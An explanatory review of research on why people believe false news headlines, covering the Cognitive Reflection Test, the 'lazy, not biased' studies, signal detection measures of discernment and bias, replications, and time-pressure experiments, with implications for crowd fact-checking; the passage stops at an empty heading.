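# Lazy thinking in judgments of news headlines, and what it means for crowd fact-checking

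## What headline experiments measure, and the explanations they test

Research on false news grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election, when fabricated political stories drew large audiences on Facebook and other social media. Psychologists who study the subject mostly show people a mixture of true and false headlines and ask which are accurate. Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* (2019) included the headline of an invented story, "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta." Robby Mook managed Hillary Clinton's campaign and John Podesta chaired it.

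A reader might have believed this headline after glancing at it, without wondering how a reporter came to witness the scene. A reader who disliked Clinton might have believed it because they wanted it to be true. Someone else might have shared it for a laugh without deciding whether it was true. Psychologists have built theories around each of these possibilities, and they disagree about how much of the error each one explains. The disagreement matters in practice because several ways of checking facts online, including Community Notes on X, depend on the judgments of ordinary readers.

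### The headline task

In a headline task, people rate true and false news headlines for accuracy, or say whether they would share them. For the first study in *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand chose 15 true and 15 false headlines. The false ones came from Snopes, a fact-checking website, and the true ones came from mainstream outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post* at around the same time. Each set had five headlines that would please Democrats, five that would please Republicans and five with no political content. The false headlines for Democrats included "Pennsylvania Federal Court Grants Legal Authority to REMOVE TRUMP After Russian Meddling". One of the non-political false headlines said that Iceland was paying immigrants to marry Icelandic women.

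Researchers pretest headlines to check which party each one favours, rather than relying on their own judgment. Pennycook and Rand first asked 195 other people to assume each political headline was accurate and rate it from 1 (more favourable to Democrats) to 5 (more favourable to Republicans). The false Democratic headlines averaged 2.3 and the true ones 2.4, while the false and true Republican headlines both averaged 3.7. This match was important because, if the false headlines had been more partisan than the true ones, the effect of a reader's politics could have been mistaken for an inability to tell true from false. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues, 2021) includes a pretest of headlines about politics and COVID-19 as a model of good practice.

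Participants see each headline as it would look in a Facebook post, with a picture, byline and source. Pennycook and Rand asked participants whether they had come across the story before, how accurate its claim was (on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very"), and whether they would consider sharing it online. Participants have to answer from what they already know. In their second study, Pennycook and Rand excluded those who admitted to looking the headlines up.

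Some studies vary this design. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, randomly assigned people either to judge accuracy or to say what they would share, so that answering one question could not affect answers to the other. They also included only people who said they would consider sharing political content. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, added hyperpartisan headlines as a third category. These typically cover real events but give them a misleading slant.

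These experiments differ from scrolling through a feed. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, point out that almost every such experiment uses equal numbers of true and false headlines, a proportion nobody meets online. They add that false items from fact-checkers and true items from mainstream newspapers may differ in ways other than truth, and that participants may guess that misinformation is the topic and answer accordingly. Also, when participants answer the sharing question, they are only saying what they would do.

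### Fast answers and slow ones

Much of the theory behind these experiments comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Intuitive processes, often labelled System 1, run automatically and produce an answer as soon as a person sees a problem. Analytic thinking, or System 2, is slow and effortful, and can check or override a first impression. Psychologists call people cognitive misers because they tend to avoid mental effort, though some avoid it more than others.

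The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures that difference between people. In its best-known problem, people have to work out the price of a ball, knowing that it costs $1.10 together with a bat and that the bat is a dollar dearer. The intuitive answer, 10 cents, is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10. The ball therefore costs 5 cents.

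The arithmetic is easy, but solving the problem requires enough suspicion of "10 cents" to check it. The other two original items also have a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in five minutes, but the intuitive answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, but the intuitive answer is day 24. Pennycook and Rand used a reworded version of these three items together with four that require no calculation.

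A CRT score describes a person's thinking habits but does not show how that person thought about a particular headline. Sultan and colleagues note that psychologists still do not know exactly what the test measures. High scorers might spend more time on a headline, be less inclined to believe things in general, or use better clues, such as the source's reputation. Dual-process theory also allows for correct intuitions. Pennycook and Rand stress in *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021) that first impressions are often right and that careful thought can go wrong.

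### Believing for want of thought

According to the lack-of-reasoning account, people believe false headlines mainly because they do not think enough. Pennycook and Rand call this the classical reasoning account because it applies to news the older view that reasoning generally improves judgment. The Clinton headline is vivid, and to some readers it sounds familiar. With a moment's thought, readers would realize that every news broadcast in the country would have led with a presidential candidate striking her own staff on election night, but those who stop at their first impression do not get that far.

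If the account is right, people who think more analytically, as measured by the CRT, should be better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not a headline favors their own side. A Trump supporter with a high CRT score should doubt the Clinton story more than one with a low score.

However, Pennycook and Rand concede in their 2021 review that reasoning may not help people whose background knowledge is badly distorted, for instance by years of partisan media or a campaign of false claims by political leaders. Someone who has absorbed false ideas about climate science can think at length and still reach a false answer.

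### Sharing without thinking about truth

The inattention account tries to explain why people share falsehoods. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) assumes that people can often tell true from false and would rather not spread falsehoods. On this account, they spread them anyway because they aren't thinking about accuracy when they share. A feed mixes news with family photographs and cat videos, and a running count of likes leads users to think about what their friends will enjoy.

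Pennycook and his collaborators put this into a formula for the value, or utility, that a person expects from sharing an item. With only two considerations in play, falsehood and political appeal, it reduces to:

U = −a₁ × β₁ × F + a₂ × β₂ × P

F is how false or misleading the item is, and P is how well it suits the person's politics. The two β terms represent preferences, namely how much the person minds spreading falsehood and how much they enjoy helping their side. The two a terms represent attention, and each is either 1 or 0. The higher U is, the more likely the person is to share the item.

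Suppose someone cares more about accuracy than politics (β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2) and sees a false headline that suits their side (F = 1, P = 1). If they consider both, U = −3 + 2 = −1, and they probably won't share it. If the feed has distracted them from accuracy, a₁ = 0 and U = +2, so they probably will share it, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Pennycook and colleagues compare this explanation, inattention, with two others. People might share a false headline out of confusion, because they believe it, or by preference, because they know it is false but care more about something else, such as their party. Experimenters can test inattention against preference by getting people to think about accuracy before they choose what to share. This reminder should reduce the sharing of false headlines if inattention is the cause, but change nothing if people already know the headlines are false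 and don't mind.

The inattention account also predicts that accuracy ratings will follow the truth much more closely than sharing choices do. Such a gap is weaker evidence, because it could have a more mundane cause. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* suggests that the gap could come from how researchers frame the two questions.

Inattention and too little reasoning are different failures. Imagine that Ana and Ben both repost the Clinton headline. Ana asked herself whether it was true, felt that it was, and thought no further. Ben would have called it nonsense if anyone had asked him, but he was busy trying to think of the funniest caption. Ana needed to think harder, whereas Ben was already thinking hard about the caption and needed only a reminder that truth mattered. In *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake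 news*, a survey of the field, Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude that analytic thinking protects people when they direct it at whether a claim is true. Pennycook and Rand write in their review that people "fail to stop and reflect about the accuracy" of what they see, a description that fits both Ana and Ben.

Asking people how accurate a headline is makes them think about accuracy, which removes the inattention that might otherwise lead them to share a false one. Accuracy ratings can therefore test whether people reason too little or with a bias, but evidence about inattention has to come from their decisions about what to share.

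### Reasoning toward a congenial answer

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person steers toward a conclusion they want. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan applies the idea to political disputes over facts and argues that much of this reasoning protects a person's standing in a group. One citizen's mistaken belief about climate change has no effect on the climate, but if they disagree with friends and neighbours about it, they may lose trust and company. Individuals therefore have more to gain from beliefs that fit their group than from following the evidence, and they favour those beliefs without noticing. Applied to headlines, this means that people will too readily accept congenial ones and dismiss uncongenial ones, whether true or false.

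Kahan makes the stronger claim that reflection increases partisan bias, whereas many psychologists would expect careful thought to limit it. An unreflective person can stay in line with the group by copying friends and following trusted politicians. A skilled reasoner can also pick apart inconvenient evidence, work out where the group's interest lies on an unfamiliar technical question, and see sooner which facts threaten that interest. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a summary from Kahan's research group, describes such people as using their skill to "ferret out" support for their side and to explain away the rest.

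Kahan's account and the lack-of-reasoning account make conflicting predictions here. If Kahan is right about headlines, Trump supporters with high CRT scores should believe the Clinton story more often than Trump supporters with low scores. This pattern, in which better analytic thinkers favour congenial headlines more strongly, is called motivated reflection.

Even a clear partisan tilt in the ratings would not prove motivated reasoning, because it could also come from different prior beliefs. Someone who has watched Fox News for ten years and someone who has watched MSNBC hold different beliefs about how politicians behave, so they can judge the same headline honestly and reach different verdicts. Pennycook and Rand argue that distrusting a report that contradicts much of what one has learned is sometimes good inference. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues,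 2025) likewise treats strong prior beliefs as an alternative to motivated reasoning. A headline task can measure the tilt, but finding its cause takes further experiments, such as ones that change what people believe before they rate the headlines.

### Discernment and response bias

Researchers separate discernment, which is how well someone distinguishes true headlines from false ones, from response bias, which is a general tendency to call headlines true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are. The simplest measure of discernment is the average accuracy rating a person gives to true headlines minus the average they give to false ones. Someone who calls every headline false catches every false one but scores zero, because they rate the true headlines just as low.

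Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, supplies a more exact measure of each. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out how it applies to headlines. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F (no longer the falsehood term in the sharing formula) the share of false headlines that the person calls true. Then:

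d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive numbers and smaller ones negative. Discernment is d′: zero means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart, and higher is better. Response bias is c, the point on a scale of apparent truth above which the person says "true". A negative c marks someone who accepts headlines easily, a positive c someone who demands a lot. (Sultan and colleagues report response bias with the sign reversed, so that positive means readier to believe.)

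A hypothetical reader judges 20 headlines that favour her party, ten true and ten false. She rates eight of the true ones and three of the false ones as true, so H = 0.8 and F = 0.3. The z values are 0.84 and −0.52, which gives d′ = 1.37 and c = −0.16. She then judges 20 headlines that favour the other party, again ten true and ten false, and rates seven of the true ones and two of the false ones as true. This gives H = 0.7 and F = 0.2, with z values of 0.52 and −0.84. Her d′ is again 1.37, but c is +0.16.

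She got 15 out of 20 right both times. Her politics moved her threshold and left her discernment where it was. A study that looked only at false headlines would have found that she believed three congenial ones and two uncongenial ones, and might have concluded that partisanship had damaged her ability to spot falsehood. (If a reader gets every true headline right, z(H) is infinite. One common repair replaces a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines of that kind, so that ten out of ten counts as 0.95.)

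The explanations of belief make different predictions about d′ and c. If people err because they think too little, d′ should rise with CRT scores. If they favour their own side, c should be lower for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones, as it was for this reader. If Kahan's stronger claim holds, that gap in c should widen as CRT scores rise. Batailler and colleagues note that all of these could be true at once, since d′ and c can vary independently. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) build their review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, around the same quantities, but call them truth sensitivity (d′), overall threshold (c) and myside bias (the difference in threshold between congenial and uncongenial claims).

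### Why the cause matters for collected ratings

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that different errors need different remedies, and this also applies to any system that collects readers' ratings. Averaging many people's ratings tends to cancel out careless mistakes that point in no common direction, but not a political tilt that thousands of raters share, unless raters from the other side offset it. Inattention of Ben's kind may matter less to such a system than to a news feed, because a request to rate a claim's accuracy already draws the rater's attention to accuracy. The choice of raters also depends on why people err. If the main reason is that they think too little, an operator could improve the results by recruiting people who score well on the CRT. If Kahan is right, those recruits would have the strongest partisan bias.

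## The "lazy, not biased" studies

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand tested Kahan's account against the lack-of-reasoning account in two studies with 3,446 participants. Kahan's account predicts that good analytic thinkers will be more likely to believe false headlines that favor their own side, but they found no sign of this. Whether people are therefore "lazy, not biased" is harder to say, because it depends partly on which headlines they judge and partly on what "bias" means.

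### Samples, headlines and registered analyses

Pennycook and Rand recruited both samples on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so neither sample was nationally representative. They ran the first study on 5 and 6 January 2017. Of the 843 people who started, 802 finished, close to the planned 800. Participants had to choose between Clinton and Trump for president, and 483 chose Clinton and 317 chose Trump. A "Trump supporter" in these data may therefore be someone who voted for a third candidate or did not vote.

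Each participant rated the 15 true and 15 false headlines in random order and then took the seven-item CRT. Four of the items need no calculation. One of these reads roughly, "A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left?" The tempting answer is seven, but the right one is eight. Scores on these four items correlated at .57 with scores on the three numerical ones.

Before collecting the data, Pennycook and Rand preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis suits them after seeing the results. The registered analyses included the correlations between CRT scores and accuracy ratings, and the comparison of Clinton and Trump supporters. They departed from the plan once, using the full four-point accuracy scale instead of reducing it to two categories, and report that both versions gave equivalent results. Their analyses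 of discernment were post hoc rather than preregistered. These include the finding that people had better discernment for congenial headlines, and much of the case against partisan bias depends on that finding.

For the second study, the researchers used the control groups from five experiments they had run in July and August 2017 on a fact-checking intervention. These 2,644 people rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines, and 11 of the 24 had not appeared in the first study. The researchers had invited 1,463 people who had earlier described themselves as conservative, so the sample was closer to an even split, with 55.6% preferring Clinton. They had not preregistered the CRT analyses for these data, but they followed the same procedure as before.

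### How CRT scores related to belief

The table gives the correlations between CRT scores and accuracy ratings. A negative number in the "False" column means better analytic thinkers gave false headlines lower ratings, and a positive number in the last column means they had better discernment. Numbers in italics were not statistically significant.

| Study | Voters | Headlines favour | False | True | Discernment |
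|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinton | Democrats | −.25 | .13 | .28 |
| 1 | Clinton | Republicans | −.16 | *−.03* | .10 |
| 1 | Clinton | Neither | −.16 | *.07* | .19 |
| 1 | Trump | Democrats | −.12 | .15 | .23 |
| 1 | Trump | Republicans | *−.08* | .16 | .20 |
| 1 | Trump | Neither | *−.09* | .18 | .23 |
| 2 | Clinton | Democrats | −.20 | .08 | .23 |
| 2 | Clinton | Republicans | −.21 | *.04* | .19 |
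| 2 | Trump | Democrats | −.17 | *−.01* | .15 |
| 2 | Trump | Republicans | −.14 | *.04* | .15 |

Kahan's account predicts positive correlations where voters rate false headlines that favour their own side. All four are negative, at −.25 and −.20 for Clinton supporters and −.08 and −.14 for Trump supporters. The −.08 could easily be chance, since with 317 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.19 to +.03. The first study alone therefore does not show that reflection helped Trump supporters to reject the Clinton story and others like it, though its results make it unlikely that reflection made them much more credulous. The second study, with 1,168 Trump supporters, gives stronger evidence of a negative correlation.

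Most of the improvement came from doubting false headlines. CRT scores were only weakly related to belief in true ones, and in the second study hardly at all. Across all participants and headlines, CRT scores were also only modestly correlated with discernment (.27 in the first study and .22 in the second), accounting for about 7% and 5% of the differences between people. Pennycook and Rand reply that correlations of this size are typical in research on individual differences, which is fair, but much of the variation is still left for other causes to explain.

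### The argument, step by step

To get from these numbers to "lazy, not biased", one has to accept something like the following:

1. Better analytic thinkers believe congenial false headlines less, so people are not using their reasoning to defend such headlines.
2. These headlines are a fair sample of the misleading political news that people meet.
3. People separate true from false better among congenial headlines, so partisanship is not what makes them fall for false ones.
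4. The CRT measures how willing people are to think.
5. High scorers judge headlines better because they think more.

On this basis, Pennycook and Rand describe people's susceptibility as "driven more by lazy thinking than it is by partisan bias per se". Critics have mostly accepted the correlations but challenged the assumptions around them.

### Headlines that are easy to doubt

People who invent stories to attract clicks have little reason to make them believable on a second look. If most of the false headlines were absurd, a little thought would be enough to reject them, and the experiment's design would favour the lack-of-reasoning account.

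To examine this, Pennycook and Rand calculated how strongly CRT scores correlated with belief in each of the 22 false and 22 true political headlines from the two studies. They did this separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations. In the pretest, other people had rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 to 7. These plausibility ratings strongly predicted the CRT correlations (r = .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters). High CRT scorers were more doubtful than low scorers about headlines rated below the middle of the scale, and more inclined to believe those rated above it. The party that a headline favoured was not significantly related to the CRT correlations in either group.

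This evidence suggests that reflective people judge a story more by how plausible it is than by whom it helps. Relying on plausibility is only useful when plausible stories tend to be true. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that high scorers relied on it because it correlated with truth in this set of headlines. Reflective people should have much less of an advantage when a false story is plausible, and they might even be misled by a true story that sounds ridiculous.

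The political slant of the headlines also made a small difference. In an appendix, Pennycook and Rand reanalysed the individual ratings with a statistical model that estimates the effect of CRT scores at each end of the partisanship and plausibility scales. Among Trump supporters, the estimated effect on belief moved from −0.21 for the most pro-Democratic headlines to +0.06 for the most pro-Republican ones, in the direction Kahan would predict. This shift was statistically significant, but only about a quarter as large as the shift from the least to the most plausible headlines (−0.58 to +0.55). The political shift was even smaller among Clinton supporters.

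The plausibility ratings may also partly reflect partisanship. Pennycook and Rand used Trump supporters' pretest ratings to predict the results for Trump supporters, and did the same for Clinton supporters. If Trump supporters thought a story about a drunken Clinton was more likely because they disliked her, the analysis would count part of their partisanship as plausibility.

Kahan has suggested a more drastic reading, that nobody really falls for such headlines. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford tested this in *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)* by counting how many false headlines each participant had rated as accurate. Most participants had accepted at least some, even though false headlines got low ratings on average.

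### Hyperpartisan headlines

Using less absurd headlines is a better answer to the worry about absurd ones. Ross and colleagues chose hyperpartisan headlines because a slanted report of a real event gives readers more room to argue themselves into believing it. One headline began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox". Trump had said something on television that prosecutors then used, but the headline left out what he said.

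In June 2018, Ross and colleagues showed 30 headlines, without the names of the outlets, to 996 people from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey supplier that matched its sample to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Some participants judged whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", while the others said whether they would share it. As in the earlier studies, the main analysis grouped people by whether they preferred Clinton or Trump. Ross and colleagues had planned to use party preference and switched during peer review, but they report very similar results either way.

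Again, better analytic thinkers were no more likely to believe false or hyperpartisan headlines that suited their politics. In most groups they were also better at telling true headlines from hyperpartisan ones, with correlations from .08 to .38. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend entirely on outlandish, made-up headlines.

The results broken down by party fit the lack-of-reasoning account less well. Among Democrats, high scorers were clearly more doubtful than low scorers about hyperpartisan headlines that favoured Republicans (−.26 on Mechanical Turk and −.25 on Lucid), but hardly more doubtful about those that favoured their own party (−.04 and −.10, neither significant). Among Republicans on Mechanical Turk, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to believe true headlines that favoured Republicans (.22) and less likely to believe true headlines that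 favoured Democrats (−.21).

One would expect motivated reflection to produce that split over true headlines, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the split is compatible with Kahan's account, though only for Republicans. They suggest this could be because reflective conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than reflective liberals, because the choice of headlines was unlucky, or because the Republican group mixed libertarians, who tend to score well on the CRT, with social conservatives. The Lucid sample showed only a faint version of the split (.06 and −.07, neither significant), and the experimenters had not designed the study to look for it. Their conclusion, that reasoning helps more than it hurts "on balance" and that political motives may sometimes make it ineffective, is much milder than "lazy, not biased".

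### The Hungarian replication

*Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (Faragó, Krekó and Orosz, 2023) repeated the first study in Hungary. According to the paper, the government there had spent over a decade gaining control of most media outlets, and those outlets regularly spread disinformation. In April 2021, the polling company Medián surveyed 991 adults, representative of Hungarians who use the internet at least weekly. Participants rated 15 true and 15 false headlines, divided equally among those that favoured Viktor Orbán's government, those that favoured the opposition and those with no political content. One false non-political headline said that telepathy exists and anyone can learn it. The CRT had the same seven items as in the American studies.

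Across the whole sample, CRT scores correlated with discernment at .27, the same as in Pennycook and Rand's first study. Among opposition voters, higher CRT scores went with less belief in false headlines of every kind. The correlations were −.27 for headlines that favoured the government, −.09 for those that favoured the opposition and −.23 for non-political ones. Among government voters, the correlation was −.18 for false non-political headlines, but only −.02 for false headlines that favoured the government and −.01 for those that favoured the opposition.

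Among government voters, CRT scores were almost uncorrelated with belief in either kind of false political headline (−.02 and −.01), which does not support Faragó and colleagues' claim that analytic thinking protected both groups of voters against both kinds. Government voters' discernment did rise slightly with CRT scores (.10 for headlines that favoured the government, and a non-significant .08 for those that favoured the opposition), mostly because high scorers were slightly more likely to believe true headlines. A formal test confirmed that discernment rose more with reflection among opposition voters than among government voters.

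The contrast with non-political headlines is the most informative result, because the same government voters' scores on the same test did predict whether they would see through claims about telepathy. The test therefore measured something about them that was useful for judging non-political headlines but not political ones. Faragó and colleagues think that years of propaganda left these voters less motivated to think critically about the news. The voters may instead have thought about the news and relied on what they had learned from the same media, which is the exception Pennycook and Rand allow for when background knowledge is badly distorted. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

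Neither explanation supports Kahan's stronger claim, because reflective government voters were no more likely than unreflective ones to believe falsehoods that favoured the government. But the results show that thinking harder can fail to help a whole political group. Pennycook and Rand offer a similar explanation for Kahan's finding that analytic thinkers are further apart on climate change. They argue that even very reflective members of the public lack the training to judge the science, so more thought does not reliably lead them to the right answer.

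### Bias that discernment does not show

Pennycook and Rand's finding about headlines that suit people's politics is the hardest to use as evidence against bias. In both studies, participants separated true headlines from false ones better when the headlines suited their politics. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Pennycook and Rand inferred that motivated reasoning was not leading people to prefer false headlines that matched their politics.

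Gawronski, in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, objects that these studies look for partisan bias in discernment, when it shows in how readily people believe congenial news overall. Suppose a reader rates the believability of congenial headlines at 3.0 on average when they are true and 2.0 when they are false, and uncongenial ones at 2.5 and 1.7. Her discernment, the gap between her ratings of true and false headlines, is better for congenial headlines (1.0 against 0.8), but she also finds congenial falsehoods easier to believe than uncongenial ones (2.0 against 1.7).

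Pennycook and Rand's participants behaved like this reader. Clinton supporters tended to rate false pro-Democratic headlines as more accurate than false pro-Republican ones, and Trump supporters did the reverse. Pennycook and Rand report this and suggest that it came from different prior beliefs about what is plausible. They may be right, but they are explaining a partisan tilt, so they accept that it exists. They answered Gawronski in *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021). The words in brackets limit the claim to telling false news from true, which their discernment scores can support.

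The advantage on congenial headlines was also uneven. In the first study, Clinton supporters were much better than Trump supporters at telling true pro-Democratic headlines from false ones, but Trump supporters had no advantage on pro-Republican headlines and did somewhat worse on non-political ones. In the second study, each group did better than the other on its own side's headlines, though the Trump supporters' lead was small (0.10 standard deviations).

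Pennycook and Rand had standardized their discernment scores around an average of zero, which hid whether people could tell true headlines from false ones at all. Stafford calculated d′ for each participant from the raw responses and found that they could. Average d′ was well above zero even for the least reflective participants judging uncongenial headlines. In the first study, d′ also rose more steeply with CRT scores for congenial headlines, so the congenial advantage was mostly confined to reflective people. Stafford reads this as the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. He is right if motivated reasoning is supposed to damage discernment. But d′ excludes response bias by design, so his graphs cannot show whether the same people applied a lower threshold to congenial headlines. Batailler and colleagues analysed both quantities in the same data and found no evidence that reflection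 changed the size of the partisan difference in thresholds.

The word "more" in "more by lazy thinking" also requires a comparison of size. Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022), in *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, turned several theories into formulas and tested how well each predicted the individual answers in Pennycook and Rand's two studies. A model based on the lack-of-reasoning account predicted 65% of the answers correctly, and one based on Kahan's account predicted 55%. A third model, which combined party loyalty with the familiarity of the headline, predicted 83%.

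The models were not compared on equal terms, so this result is weaker evidence for partisanship than it looks. Borukhson and colleagues fitted the 83% model separately to each participant, using eight adjustable numbers for 24 or 30 answers, and tested it on the same answers. They fitted the other two models to everyone at once. The lack-of-reasoning model had a different advantage, because its formula included whether each headline was true. It still did worse than predicting that everyone would answer every question correctly, which was right 71% of the time. The results do count against Kahan's account as a description of these data, but they don't show whether laziness or party loyalty matters more.

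### What a CRT score stands for

Calling low scorers "lazy" implies that they could think harder but don't bother. Someone can also miss the bat-and-ball problem because they are bad at arithmetic, and some psychologists argue that the CRT mainly measures numeracy or general cognitive ability. Pennycook and Rand reply that CRT scores predict things like religious belief and moral judgment even after controlling for numeracy and cognitive ability. Their four non-numerical items also reduce the role of arithmetic. Still, Pennycook and Rand accept that the test partly measures numeracy, and say that further work must show whether the willingness to think is what matters for headlines. Until then, lower ability fits the correlations about as well as laziness does.

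In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 people in Argentina to judge 15 true and 15 false statements by politicians, which the fact-checking organization Chequeado had already checked. They measured numeracy separately from CRT score. With numeracy, age and education held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT had a d′ only 0.016 higher on average, and the 95% interval included zero (−0.015 to 0.046). High scorers were slightly more sceptical of all statements, true or false.

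This is a reason not to treat the American result as general, but it does not show that the American correlations were really about numeracy. Perez Santangelo and Solovey's study differed from the American studies in several ways. Their participants were 58 years old on average and took only the three numerical CRT items, because the researchers left out three others by mistake. A politician's false claim about the economy may also be much more plausible than an invented story about a drunken candidate, and high scorers in the American studies seemed to rely on plausibility. Because the CRT and a numeracy test overlap, adjusting for one can remove part of the thinking that the other is meant to measure.

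Another complaint is that many Mechanical Turk workers have already seen the bat-and-ball problem. Pennycook and Rand point to an analysis of more than 2,500 participants, in which repeated exposure did not significantly weaken the test's ability to predict any of 17 other measures.

### From correlation to cause

Even if the CRT measured willingness to think perfectly, high scorers might judge headlines better for some other reason, and Pennycook and Rand checked several. Adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism reduced the relationship between CRT scores and discernment only a little, from .27 to .22 in the first study and from .22 to .19 in the second. Random clicking could also create a correlation, because people who did it would do badly on both the CRT and the headlines. But the results were similar when Pennycook and Rand scored the CRT by counting the tempting wrong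 answers, which random clicking would not especially produce.

The correlation in the first study was still .24 without the headlines that participants had seen before, so high scorers were not simply remembering the news. Recognizing a trustworthy outlet doesn't seem to explain the correlation either. Faragó and colleagues hid the source from half of their participants, and this did not change how CRT scores related to accuracy ratings.

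General political knowledge is harder to exclude. Someone who follows the news closely knows roughly what a federal court can do to a sitting president, and could reject the headline about removing Trump at a glance, without having seen it before. If such people also tend to do well on the CRT, the same correlations would appear even if nobody thought hard about any headline. Researchers recorded response times in some of these studies, but a slow answer can come from slow reading or distraction as well as careful thought. Finding out whether thinking itself improves judgment takes experiments that make people think more, or less, before answering.

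## Experiments that make readers think more or less before judging

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people to judge the same headline twice, first in a hurry and then with as much time as they liked. This design shows how one person's answer changes with time to think, which a CRT correlation can't show because it compares different people. Given more time, people became less likely to believe false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured. Most later experiments also find that haste makes judgments slightly worse, but their results differ on whether it affects true headlines as well as false ones.

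### A hurried answer and a second look

For the main experiment, Bago and colleagues recruited 1,012 people on Mechanical Turk. They planned for 600 to judge each headline twice and 400 to judge each once. Everyone saw 16 political headlines from the pool used in *Lazy, not biased*, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Participants answered yes or no to whether each headline described "an event that actually happened in an accurate way".

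People in the two-answer group first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then had seven seconds to judge a headline while keeping the dots in mind. Remembering the dots took up working memory, which analytic thinking needs, so participants had to rely more on their first impression. They then saw the headline again and gave a second answer, this time with no dots or deadline. The comparison group judged each headline once, also without dots or a deadline.

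The change from first to second answer was mostly confined to false headlines. Bago and colleagues report the change in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses. The log-odds of accepting a false headline fell by 0.38, which multiplies the odds by about 0.68. If 30% of people accepted a false headline in a hurry, about 23% would accept it after thinking. For true headlines, the model adds back 0.36, so the log-odds barely changed (−0.02). These figures assume that false headlines are the model's baseline, which fits the paper's description of the result. An earlier test on 623 people, using headlines with no political content, also found that discernment improved with time to think.

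Asking readers the same question twice may suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. But the comparison group answered only once, without hurrying, and still separated true from false headlines better than the other group did in its hurried answers. Such a hint therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

People may also stick to their first answer to be consistent. Bago and colleagues found signs of this for uncongenial and non-political headlines, where second answers were less accurate than the comparison group's single answers. Sticking to first answers would make the benefit of thinking look smaller than it is.

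The deadline was seven seconds, the average time that 104 other people took to read a headline, so slower readers may barely have finished while faster ones had already begun to think. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, which uses the same two-answer method, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed deadline or memory load that rules out deliberation. The experiment therefore compares less thinking with more, and probably also hurried reading with careful reading.

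### Whether thinking widened the partisan gap

If Kahan is right, second answers should be more partisan than first ones. Bago and colleagues found no such change. Participants accepted congenial headlines more often than uncongenial ones by about the same margin in both answers (estimated change 0.004, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17). Compared with the one-answer group, people under time pressure were also more likely to reject true headlines that favoured the other party. Time to think seems to have helped people accept these headlines, which is the opposite of what Kahan's account predicts.

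The estimate is too imprecise to establish that thinking left partisanship unchanged. The partisan margin on false headlines started at only about 0.21, so at one end of the interval, thinking would have widened it by three-quarters. The results make a large increase in partisanship unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the first answers were partisan because of different prior beliefs or because of party loyalty. Bago and colleagues tested only the version of motivated reasoning in which deliberation causes the partisan bias, and they say other versions may make different predictions. Giving people a few extra seconds with a headline also can't show what happens when someone spends months choosing sources they agree with and rehearsing arguments with friends.

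Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, give a more precise estimate for the average reader. They randomly assigned 760 American Democrats and Republicans to judge 32 headlines with either six seconds for each or unlimited time. Both groups were more inclined to call headlines true when they suited their politics, and the time limit did not change this (a difference of 0.00, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08).

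Their results for the most reflective readers are less reassuring. Without a deadline, people with high CRT scores favoured congenial headlines slightly more than low scorers did, which is motivated reflection, whereas there was no clear sign of this with a deadline. Kahan would expect this pattern, but the difference between the groups with and without a deadline could be due to chance. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, also found a slightly larger partisan gap among high scorers (r = .12). Extra time does not seem to make the average reader more partisan, but these experiments do not settle whether it does for people who are especially good at reasoning.

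### How much harm haste does

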